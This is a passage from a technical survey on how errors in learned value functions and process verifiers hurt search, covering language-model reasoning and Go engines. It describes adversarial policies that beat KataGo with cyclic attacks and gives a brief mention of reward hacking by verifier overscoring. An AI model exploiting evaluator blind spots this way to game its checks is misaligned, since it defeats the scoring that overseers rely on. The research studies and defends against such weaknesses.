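They attribute the damage to how the programs learn values. Search collects the experience, but the value function is trained to predict what the policy network would achieve, because running a search for every training example would take far too much computation. Training therefore relies on value estimates for actions that seldom appear in the data, and some of these estimates are much too high. The search then favors sequences that end in states whose values are overestimated. Adding search to MR.Q led to overestimated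 values on nearly every task, and the overestimate was smallest on the only task where search helped.

Looking three steps ahead barely reduces the error in the final value, multiplying it by 0.97 when the discount is 0.99. A longer lookahead is more likely to violate the other assumption, that the search covers every sequence. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with a chain in which one of ten actions moves forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. Even with a perfect model and perfect values, 1,000 random sequences include a successful one 63% of the time if they are three steps long, but only once in ten million times if they are ten steps long. Because the values are perfect, looking one step ahead and choosing the action with the best value would solve the problem.

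Their remedy, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of the ten estimates, both in training and when the search compares sequences. This makes it most pessimistic about unfamiliar actions, where the estimates tend to differ most. The table gives average scores on four groups of tasks, each with its own scale.

| Program | Gym | DeepMind Control | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
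|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q still did slightly worse than MR.Q without search on the DeepMind Control tasks, and even the unmodified search had helped on the humanoid with hands. But changes to the method still support the explanation. Using two value functions instead of ten lowered the Gym score by 0.63 and the score for the humanoid with hands by 0.40, while going from ten to twenty made little difference. When the search used the average of the ten estimates and only training used the lowest, those two scores fell by 0.33 and 0.19. Overestimates therefore do harm when the search chooses a sequence as well as during training, even though the search looks only three steps ahead.

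## Step-by-step search in language models

Language models can also search before an answer is finished. Each move is a reasoning step, and a process verifier scores the solution so far. This can save a lot of computation, because the program can drop a bad solution after two lines, while best-of-n would generate it in full. But the program may also drop the only solution that would have led to a correct answer, and it runs that risk at every step.

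### How a process verifier steers generation

A step is usually a line or paragraph, and the text written so far is called a prefix. Step-level beam search applies the beam search of translation systems to whole steps. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, use this version:

1. The base model writes K candidate first steps.
2. The verifier scores them, and the program keeps the b candidates with the highest scores.
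3. The base model writes K/b continuations of each survivor, which makes K candidates again.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until all b solutions are finished.

With K = 64 and b = 8, each survivor gets eight continuations. With b = 1, the search is greedy. If K equals b, the program never drops a candidate, and choosing among the finished solutions is best-of-n.

Stepwise rejection sampling draws one step from the base model, keeps it with a probability proportional to its score, and otherwise draws again, so it doesn't rank candidates. MCTS works as it does in games, with reasoning steps as moves. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes how to train a value model for MCTS. The base model completes a prefix several times, and the value model learns to predict the average result.

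That average differs from h*, which in classical search is the cost of the best path onward. The average result can't exceed the best attainable one, so even with perfect training, a value trained this way is a pessimistic estimate of the best attainable reward, whereas an admissible estimate is never pessimistic.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that beam search can fail even when every prefix's score is exactly the average reward of its completions. Suppose the base model generates 20 random binary digits. An answer that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Through the first ten digits, prefixes that start with 1 therefore score 1/512, and those that start with 0 score 1/1,024. A beam search that keeps up to 512 prefixes has dropped every prefix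 that starts with 0 by the tenth digit, so it earns 1/512. Stepwise rejection sampling with the same scores starts with 0 a third of the time, and then always earns 1.

### Beam search against repeated sampling

Yu and colleagues compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently. They used the base models Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and MATH. They tested both kinds of process verifier, one trained on final answers to estimate the chance of success and one trained on step labels to predict whether each step was correct.

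They counted a problem as solved if at least one of the finished solutions was correct. They call the share of problems solved "coverage", a word that refers to a density ratio elsewhere in this text. The table gives beam search's lead over repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath as the base model. Level 5 is the hardest, and the last row is for verifiers and base models trained only on Levels 1 to 4.

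| MATH problems | Outcome-trained, 1 solution | Outcome-trained, 32 solutions | Step-trained, 1 solution | Step-trained, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unseen in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

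Beam search was better for producing a single solution but worse for producing 32. The same reversal appeared on GSM8K, where beam search ended about 10 points behind with the outcome-trained verifier and 5 points behind with the step-trained one. Beam search had an advantage in this comparison, because K was eight times b, so the base model wrote roughly eight times as many steps for each finished solution.

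A problem counted as solved if any of the 32 solutions was right, so no verifier chose among them. The learned score could do harm only by keeping the program from finding a right answer, as in proof search with an exact final test.

To find out why searches failed, Yu and colleagues examined those guided by the outcome-trained verifier, which kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They completed each prefix 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called it valid if any completion reached the correct answer. Between 77% and 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and benchmark, had generated valid prefixes at some step and then pruned all of them. In the rest, the base model had failed to produce a valid prefix.

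Here the search loses good answers because they rank too low, the effect of a pessimistic error. In reward hacking, a search returns a bad answer because its score is too high. If the beam keeps eight prefixes, one large enough underestimate can push out the only valid prefix, but it would take eight overrated prefixes to do the same. A* would keep the underrated prefix on its open list and might return to it later, but beam search deletes it.

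The ranking was so poor that selecting prefixes almost at random worked better. Yu and colleagues replaced the top-eight rule with random draws weighted by exp(score/temperature). Because the scores estimate probabilities, at a temperature of 10 a prefix with the highest possible score is only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one with the lowest. These draws kept a valid prefix more often than the top-eight rule on every benchmark, by 6.1 points on MATH and 11.2 on the unseen Level 5 problems. These figures measure selection at single steps, not final answers.

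The verifiers in these experiments were small, and the step labels were noisy and incomplete. A better process verifier might improve the results. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested one in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model and the process verifier released for it on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, the better of two beam searches 71.9%, and MCTS 71.2%. These differences weren't statistically significant, but tree search generated considerably more text. Greedy best-first search, which stops at the first finished solution, scored 46.0%.

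At least one of eight independent solutions was correct on 79.8% of problems, so the verifier often failed to pick out a correct solution when there was one. The correlation between its scores and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. This favours best-of-n, which can ignore the early scores. The MCTS program also used only the scores of finished solutions, which may be why it ranked best among the tree searches.

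### Why wider and longer searches lose good prefixes

Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse the pruning mathematically in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They call a prefix viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. Assuming that a prefix's score is its true value plus a bounded bias and independent Gaussian noise, they derive lower bounds on the chance that a search loses every viable prefix.

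Suppose a greedy search has one viable candidate, and its true value exceeds that of every other candidate by two standard deviations of the score noise. Even if the scores are unbiased, at least one of 7 non-viable candidates will outscore it 29% of the time. With 63 non-viable candidates, this rises to 62%. Beam search with width b loses every viable prefix only if at least b non-viable prefixes outscore all the viable ones, which is less likely but still possible.

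A non-viable prefix can't become viable again, so the chances of keeping a viable prefix at each step multiply. If a search has a 3% chance of losing its last viable prefix at each step, it has a 40% chance of still having one after 30 steps.

However, independent Gaussian noise doesn't explain why generating more candidates failed to help in the experiments. If the base model produces one viable prefix in eight, 64 candidates include about eight viable ones, and the failure rate in the example falls from 29% to 7%. As with best-of-n, more candidates make selection worse only with other kinds of error, such as heavier-tailed noise or noisier scores for bad prefixes. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge that errors may be correlated across similar prefixes and treat that case separately.

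The idea of a non-viable prefix also suits models less well if they can detect a mistake and start again, because they can recover from almost any prefix. The multiplying losses apply most directly to models that write a solution from start to finish without revising it.

### More simulations in MCTS

MCTS doesn't delete branches, so extra simulations could in principle lead it back to a solution that looked poor at first. Few experiments have measured how accuracy on reasoning tasks changes with the number of simulations, and their results conflict.

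*Can I Have Your Order?* (2026) used MCTS to choose the order in which a diffusion language model filled in the parts of its answer. Increasing the number of simulations ninefold, from 30 to 270, improved results on MATH500 by less than 2%. *RPM-MCTS* (2025), on writing programs, and *Holistically Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Intricate Information Seeking* (2025), on questions that require gathering information, also report early gains that levelled off. But *MCTS-RAG* (2025), whose search can look up documents, still improved by 9% on the GPQA science questions between 4 and 16 simulations. *MITS* (2025) tested two older MCTS methods on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions. With more simulations, rStar kept improving, while RAP sometimes got worse.

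These results can't show whether the decline that Nguyen and Ramanujan found in artificial games also occurs in language models. That decline could take many thousands of simulations to appear, and the largest budget reported here was 270. The methods also take rewards from different sources, including retrieved knowledge and learned scores, so the curves don't isolate the effect of a learned value.

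*RPM-MCTS* reports that a competing method, SRA-MCTS, tended to end its search too early. SRA-MCTS stopped when the language model gave a solution a high enough score, and the model scored its own solutions too highly. A* can also stop too early if a goal's heuristic value is below zero.

The modest gains may also have a cause unrelated to the verifier. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes them to the visit counts. UCT gives a bonus to moves with few visits, but in language the same idea can appear as many different moves. In one of the paper's search trees, a branch that solved a problem by substitution had eight visits. A reworded version of the same derivation and a branch with a different approach had one visit each, so both received the same bonus.

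They proved for a simplified choice problem that if every inferior strategy appears in m wordings, exploration eventually loses m times as much reward as it would if all wordings of a strategy shared one count. They then trained a small network to estimate how often the search had seen similar reasoning, and used its estimates in place of visit counts. With the trained models held fixed, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.7 for Qwen3-4B. Part of the plateau in their tests therefore came from how MCTS allocated its simulations.

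### How small errors add up over steps

Stepwise rejection sampling is easier to analyse than beam search or MCTS. Suppose that answers are either right or wrong, and that the target is the base model restricted to right answers. Let V*(prefix) be the chance that the base model gives a right answer if it continues from that prefix. A program that chooses each step with a probability proportional to

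(base model's probability of the step) × V*(prefix with the step added)

samples exactly from the target. In an example by Rohatgi and colleagues, the base model picks H letters at random from a, b and c, and an answer is right if it contains no c. Drawing whole answers until one is right takes (3/2)^H attempts on average, or about 4 × 10^17 for H = 100. With exact values, stepwise sampling rejects each c as it appears and needs only about 150 letters.

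Suppose the learned value V̂ is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, and exact otherwise. The program then picks a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of ½. For ε = 0.1 this is 52.4%, which hardly matters for one letter. But the expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to H, while the random variation in their number grows only as √H, so the bias becomes easier to detect as the answer gets longer.

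Total variation measures the damage. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it runs from 0 to 1. For ε = 0.1, it comes to roughly:

| Number of letters H | Total variation from the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance is at least of order ε√H until it approaches its maximum. It can't be much larger than that if every V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V*. The probability of each step is then within a factor of (1 + ε)² of the correct one, so the KL divergence is at most 2ε² per step and 2Hε² in total. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is at most ε√H.

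In the three-letter example, every answer is still correct because V̂ is zero after a c. The errors change only how often each correct answer appears, which matters for drawing representative samples but not for finding one solution.

The same paper gives an example in which the verifier's errors lower the reward itself. An answer is a string of binary digits, and its reward is the share of 1s. The target multiplies an answer's probability by e for each 1 it contains, so 73% of the target's digits are 1s. Suppose the verifier returns the value of the prefix without its latest digit. No value is wrong by more than a factor of two, but 0 and 1 always get the same score, so the program picks them equally often and the reward falls to 50%.

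### Consistent value functions

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors don't grow with H if the learned value function V̂ is consistent, meaning it is the exact value function for some other final reward. Equivalently, V̂ at each prefix equals the average of V̂ after the base model picks the next step.

The proof is a cancellation. Stepwise sampling divides each step's weight by the total weight of all possible next steps, and consistency makes that total equal to V̂ at the current prefix. When the program multiplies the step probabilities together, each intermediate value appears once above the line and once below it. The probability of a complete answer y is therefore

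(base model's probability of y) × V̂(y) / V̂(empty prefix).

Only the errors at the two ends remain, so this probability is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of the target's for any number of steps.

The value function in the three-letter example is inconsistent. If a prefix ends in b and has value v, the average of V̂ over the next letter is (1 + ε/2)·v instead of v. Ordinary regression doesn't train a network to avoid such inconsistencies. Some value functions are consistent by construction because they define V̂ through the ratio of a tuned model's probability of the prefix to the base model's. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this consistency explains why such implicit value functions have seemed to guide generation better, although they may be harder to learn.

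They prove the theorem but don't compare it to A*. For A* without reopening, the bound on the loss is the sum of the heuristic's inconsistencies along an optimal path, so it is zero for a consistent heuristic. In both settings, disagreements between neighbouring estimates add up when the search never revisits a decision. But consistency in A* is an inequality for every edge, while in the theorem it is an equality for an average over next steps. A consistent heuristic that is zero at goals also guarantees an optimal path, whereas a consistent V̂ can still be wrong about finished answers.

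### Backtracking at random

For value functions that aren't consistent, Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler that can undo its steps. They call it VGB, and it adapts a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced in 1989 for a problem in theoretical computer science. VGB wanders over the tree of prefixes. At each prefix, it deletes the last step or adds a new one, with these weights:

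- to delete the last step, V̂(current prefix)
- to add a step, (base model's probability of the step) × V̂(prefix with the step added)

For finished answers, it uses the exact reward instead of V̂ if one is available. (In the version they analyse, the walk also stays put half the time, which prevents it from alternating between even and odd lengths.)

In the three-letter example with ε = 0.1, when a prefix in the middle of the answer ends in "a", VGB gives a relative weight of 1.1 to deleting that letter and 1.05 to adding another letter. When the prefix ends in "b", the weights are 1 and 1.05. So VGB both adds and deletes "a" a little too often.

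These two biases cancel exactly. Multiplying all the weights at a prefix by the base model's probability of that prefix doesn't change their proportions, and it gives each link in the tree the same weight from either end, the probability of the longer prefix times its V̂. In the long run, a walk that chooses links in proportion to such weights visits each point in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A finished answer has only one link, whose weight is the base model's probability of the answer times the exact reward, as the target requires. This weight doesn't depend on the learned values of unfinished prefixes.

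Those values still affect how long the walk takes. If every V̂ is within a factor of 1 + ε of V*, VGB comes close to its long-run distribution after about H²·(1 + ε)⁴ moves, ignoring logarithmic factors. The H² arises because adding and deleting are about equally likely, and such a walk needs about H² moves to cover a distance of H. When the walk stops, it may be at an unfinished prefix. It has at least a 1/(8(1 + ε)H) chance of being at a finished answer, so the program may have to run it about H times, for a total of order H³ moves. A known modification reduces the total to order H². Stepwise sampling takes H steps but doesn't correct its errors.

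Rohatgi and colleagues state that, with an exact final reward, the output converges to the target for any fixed ε. Values wrong by up to a factor of two multiply the number of moves by 16 but leave the final distribution unchanged.

The parallel with A* is again only an analogy. In A*, only optimistic errors are sure to do no more than slow the search, whereas VGB tolerates errors in both directions as long as they stay within the factor. But if a good prefix gets a score of zero, VGB never enters that branch. Beam search in effect assigns a zero to every prefix it prunes. Backtracking also resembles reopening in A*, which likewise keeps errors from adding up along the path in the A* bound.

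The experiments with VGB are small, but they support the theory. In one task, the answer is a string of blocks of four or five digits. The right choice of the second-to-last digit in each block depends on the earlier digits in a way that networks learn slowly, but the last digit shows whether that choice was right. For part of training, the value function could therefore detect a mistake only one step late. Stepwise sampling guesses at every block, so with ten blocks it gets them all right about once in 1,000 attempts. VGB can go back one digit instead of starting again. Except early in training, it found right answers faster, and its advantage was larger for longer strings.

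When a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB reproduced the target's distribution of lengths better than stepwise sampling did. The methods were about equal on the types of object in the tests and the number of distinct tests. VGB usually needed more computation.

### Errors that backtracking can't repair

Training can't guarantee that every value is within a fixed factor of the truth, so Rohatgi and colleagues also analyse average errors. They assume that, at every length, V̂/V* and V*/V̂ each average at most 1 + ε over prefixes of the target's answers. The final reward no longer has to be exact, but the guarantee is much weaker. For all but a share δ of the target's answers, VGB produces each answer with at least δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) times its probability under the target. With H = 30 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, that factor is 1/57,600. The number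 of moves in the theorem grows as H⁵, though Rohatgi and colleagues didn't try to minimise it.

Even this assumption is hard to check, because it concerns prefixes of right answers, and the base model rarely produces right answers to hard problems. Training normally measures errors on the base model's answers. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a small average error on those answers isn't enough to guarantee that any algorithm will work. If right answers begin with text the base model almost never produces, the value function can be useless after that beginning without noticeably raising the average error. When the exact final reward is unavailable, a small mean squared error in the logarithm of the value isn't enough either, even if the error is small on both the base model's answers and the target's.

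Limiting the absolute error at every prefix doesn't help unless the limit is extremely small. Suppose exactly one string of 100 binary digits is right and the base model picks digits at random. After h correct digits, the true value is 2^(h − 100), so it is at most 2^(−50), or about 10^(−15), through the first 50 digits. A verifier that returns zero for those digits and exact values afterwards is never wrong by more than that. Its regression error would be almost zero, yet it gives no help in choosing the first 50 digits. Even with an exact checker at the end, the program would need on the order of 10^15 attempts to find the right string.

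## Adversarial play against game engines

A process verifier can be useless on text that the base model almost never writes, and ordinary sampling will seldom reveal this. In a two-player game, an opponent can deliberately look for errors of this kind. Researchers have trained such opponents against the strongest Go programs, which combine a learned evaluation with MCTS. The best of these opponents beats the programs almost every time but loses to human amateurs.

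### How KataGo chooses a move

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, uses a neural network with two main outputs. The policy gives a probability to each possible move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the policy to decide which moves to explore and averages the values of the positions it reaches. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits per move.

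KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the moves the search favored and the value to predict who won. The value is therefore most reliable for the kinds of position that arise in self-play.

KataGo's value estimate is a learned verifier for unfinished games. The rules of Go give an exact result only after the game ends, when it is too late for KataGo to take back a move. AlphaProof could discard a failed proof attempt and keep searching, whereas KataGo has to commit to each move based on this estimate.

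The errors of best-of-n can be bounded because it makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is under the base model. An opponent also removes this limit. Suppose KataGo misjudges a type of position that arises in one self-play game in a million. The mistake hardly affects its average error, but an opponent who can bring about such a position in nearly every game makes it almost a million times as common.

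### Training an adversary

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary could make only legal moves and had no access to the victim's weights, but it could run the victim's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of KataGo can.

The adversary was a smaller KataGo-style program that started from random weights. It trained on games against the victim but learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit the victim rather than imitate it. Its tree search sampled the opponent's replies from the victim's policy. This underestimates the victim because it ignores the victim's own search, but simulating that search in full would have taken far too much compute.

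A random network loses every game to KataGo, which leaves it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their adversary against an early version of KataGo without search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a later version, and finally to opponents that used more and more search.

They didn't want a program that was simply better at Go, so they also checked whether ordinary players could beat the adversary. Amateurs could.

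### Passing too early

The first adversary exploited the way a game ends. Play stops when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through the much larger area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for that area.

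This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

Some people objected that KataGo was only following human custom, since human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were lost and removed them. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that it had trained on these computer rules more than any others. Still, the weakness was easy to remove. When Wang and colleagues prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. With 8 visits of search, KataGo lost only 15% of games, though it lost 88% when the adversary simulated that search exactly.

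### A ring of stones that looks safe

They then trained a new adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, which took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single GPU. They estimated this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, though a later estimate is 10%.

The new adversary used a strategy called a cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group where KataGo will surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a closed ring, and then surrounds the ring from the outside. The ring is now safe only if KataGo captures the small group in time. This is easy, and an amateur would do it, but KataGo plays elsewhere. The adversary then captures the entire ring, which decides the game.

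KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The estimate is too optimistic by nearly the largest possible amount, even though KataGo plays ordinary positions better than any human.

The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. With 4,096 visits per move, at which Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. (These last games were against KataGo without the passing rule. With the rule, the figure was 95.7%.)

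### How much more search helped

At a million visits per move, the adversary still won 82% of games, and at ten million it won 72%. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at ten million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

More search helped KataGo, but much less than it usually does. The adversary's odds of winning fell from 36 to 1 at 4,096 visits to 2.6 to 1 at ten million. On the Elo scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds, KataGo gained about 460 points. The number of visits doubled about eleven times, so the gain was roughly 41 points per doubling. KataGo's training site lists an estimate of 150 to 250 points per doubling of speed in games between KataGo's own networks. The comparison is rough because that estimate comes from games with hundreds of visits per move,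 and the gain may shrink at higher numbers.

Search corrects a wrong evaluation only if it reaches positions that are evaluated accurately. In a cyclic attack, those are the capture itself or the position just before it. Until then, almost every position in the tree has a value near 99%, so the averages barely favor the move that saves the ring. Extra visits also add little depth. If a search considers five moves at each turn, 2,400 times as many visits take it only about five moves deeper. The theorem on full lookahead doesn't help either, because Go has no discounting.

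The adversary itself needed little search. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more than that didn't help.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary had trained only against KataGo, and its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. Even so, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, so it would be expected to win no games against either program.

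People did much better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving it nine free stones. With that head start, a human professional would beat any opponent virtually every time. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

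Wang and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Timbers and colleagues, who attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose training method KataGo follows. Their adversary won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

### Attempts at a defence

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. But after a further 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

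In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo that had trained on such positions for longer. They also built their own defence over nine rounds. In each round, they trained the victim until it reliably beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved victim.

The table compares the adversaries' win rates at two levels of search. The last column expresses the change as the Elo points the victim gains per doubling of visits.

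| Victim | Adversary | Win rate with less search | Win rate with more search | Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 97% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 41 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 70 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 37 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 30 |
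| After nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 268 |

Every defence lowered the adversary's win rate, but none prevented further successful attacks. Between December 2023 and May 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the newest attacks to the training data, yet the next adversary did better than the one before. The last row is more encouraging. Training that adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train its victim, but extra search worked against it about as well as it does in ordinary play.

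The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the small group inside it. To a human, they are nearly the same attack and call for nearly the same defense. Tseng and colleagues note that an amateur could defend against any of them virtually 100% of the time. The networks learned to handle each version in turn without learning what the versions have in common.

They also found a weakness that involves no ring. In the "gift attack", KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and gets nothing in return, because the rule against repeating an earlier position prevents it from recapturing one. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more deeply.

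After nine rounds of training against attacks, the victim also lost 66% of its games at 4,096 visits to the undefended network it had started from. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the victim to resist them, which limited how many attacks it could learn from.

One suspect was the type of network. All the affected programs seem to have used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on very large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it without any retraining, and a retrained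 one won 78% at 65,536 visits. (The attack wasn't cheap in this case, since the adversary had used more than four times as much training compute as its victim.)

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that ResTNet, its hybrid of the two designs, resisted cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play itself, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same blind spots.

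### Altered positions

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for errors by changing the position instead of playing a whole game. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, they added two meaningless moves to a Go position and searched for cases where the program then made a mistake a beginner could see. Amateur players checked the examples and confirmed that 90% led the program to an obviously inferior move. According to Wang and colleagues, the method works on KataGo when KataGo uses fewer than 50 visits per move.

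Wang and colleagues object that this gives the attacker too much power. The altered game record implies that the program chose a pointless move, and an attacker who could dictate its moves could simply make it resign. Lan and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about how often a real opponent could win, but it still shows that the evaluation can change greatly when the merits of the position hardly change.

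A chess program's evaluations can be tested without an opponent. If no pawns are left, rotating the position by 180° doesn't change who is winning. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses this to test Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with MCTS. If its evaluations of a position and the rotated copy differ by d, at least one of them is wrong by d/2 or more, whatever the true value is. The paper also uses an evolutionary search to find pairs with a large d faster than random sampling would. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applies the same rotation, along with mirroring and swapping the colours, to language models that evaluate chess positions.

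These tests can reveal an error but can't rule one out, because both evaluations may be wrong by the same amount. KataGo averages its policy over rotated and reflected copies of the board before choosing a move, but it still lost to the cyclic attack.

### Average strength and worst-case error

Idealised versions of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, so before these attacks there was some reason to hope that self-play would remove such weaknesses. Real training falls short of that ideal. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compares AlphaZero's play with exact solutions in two small games and finds that strong play can still be imperfect. The network learns from games that its own earlier estimates helped produce, so an early mistake can distort later training.

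KataGo's published ratings can't reveal a weakness to cyclic attacks because they rest on about two million games, all between KataGo networks. Professionals and enthusiasts had also used KataGo for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of the weaknesses they found before they did. A better test is to freeze the finished program, train a new opponent against it and record how often that opponent wins. *GARIP* (2026) does this for programs that play Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex, though none of the programs uses tree search.

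The compute these attacks required is a reason not to read too much into them. The cyclic adversary needed thousands of GPU-days of play against a fixed victim, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games will rarely see it misjudge a ring. But most of the effort goes into finding the attack, and repeating it takes much less. Pelrine repeated it using only the game records, with no access to the opposing program's network.

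Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, made little use of these weaknesses in an ordinary match against KataGo in July 2026. He won 2–1 after receiving a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin lost the first game badly and won the second with an opening that left less of the board to fight over. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin won the deciding game, a cautious contest over territory, by 11.5 points, as 信報財經新聞 reported in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

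A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically, like a fool, even after giving them nine stones. The remark is consistent with what Pelrine did, but 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which quotes it, gives no record of such a game.

KataGo's training site announced new networks in March and April 2026, and KataGo has since released networks based on transformers, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*. These announcements report greater strength but no tests against cyclic attacks. The newest KataGo version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, but their own transformer lost to a cyclic attack, so the switch to transformers is not enough reason to think the weakness has gone.

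## Methods that limit selection on doubtful scores

KataGo lost to the cyclic attack because it estimated its chance of winning at above 99% in positions that were already going wrong. Best-of-n fails through the same kind of error when it chooses an answer that the verifier has scored too high. Some methods lower the scores of doubtful answers to keep these errors from deciding the choice. Others leave the scores unchanged and limit how far selection can move from the base model.

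### Lower confidence bounds

Suppose that for each candidate y we have a margin u(y) large enough that

L(y) = r̂(y) − u(y) ≤ r*(y).

L is called a lower confidence bound if the inequality holds with some stated high probability. If the program returns the candidate with the highest L, the optimistic error on the chosen answer is never positive. Only the pessimistic error on the best candidate, y*, remains, so the loss is at most

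r*(y*) − r̂(y*) + u(y*).

If u also limits how far r̂ can fall below r*, this is at most 2u(y*). The bound depends only on the uncertainty about the best answer, much as the suboptimality bound for A* depends only on overestimates along an optimal path.

In the earlier example, a good answer that scores 0.9 loses to a bad one that scores 1.0 but is worth only 0.2. Subtracting margins of 0.1 and 0.8 lowers the scores to 0.8 and 0.2, so the program picks the good answer. A margin of 0.8 for both is also valid, but it leaves the ranking unchanged and the bad answer still wins. The margin therefore has to be larger where the score is less reliable. However, the program will also pass over a third answer that is truly worth 1.0 if it is so unusual that its margin is 0.8.

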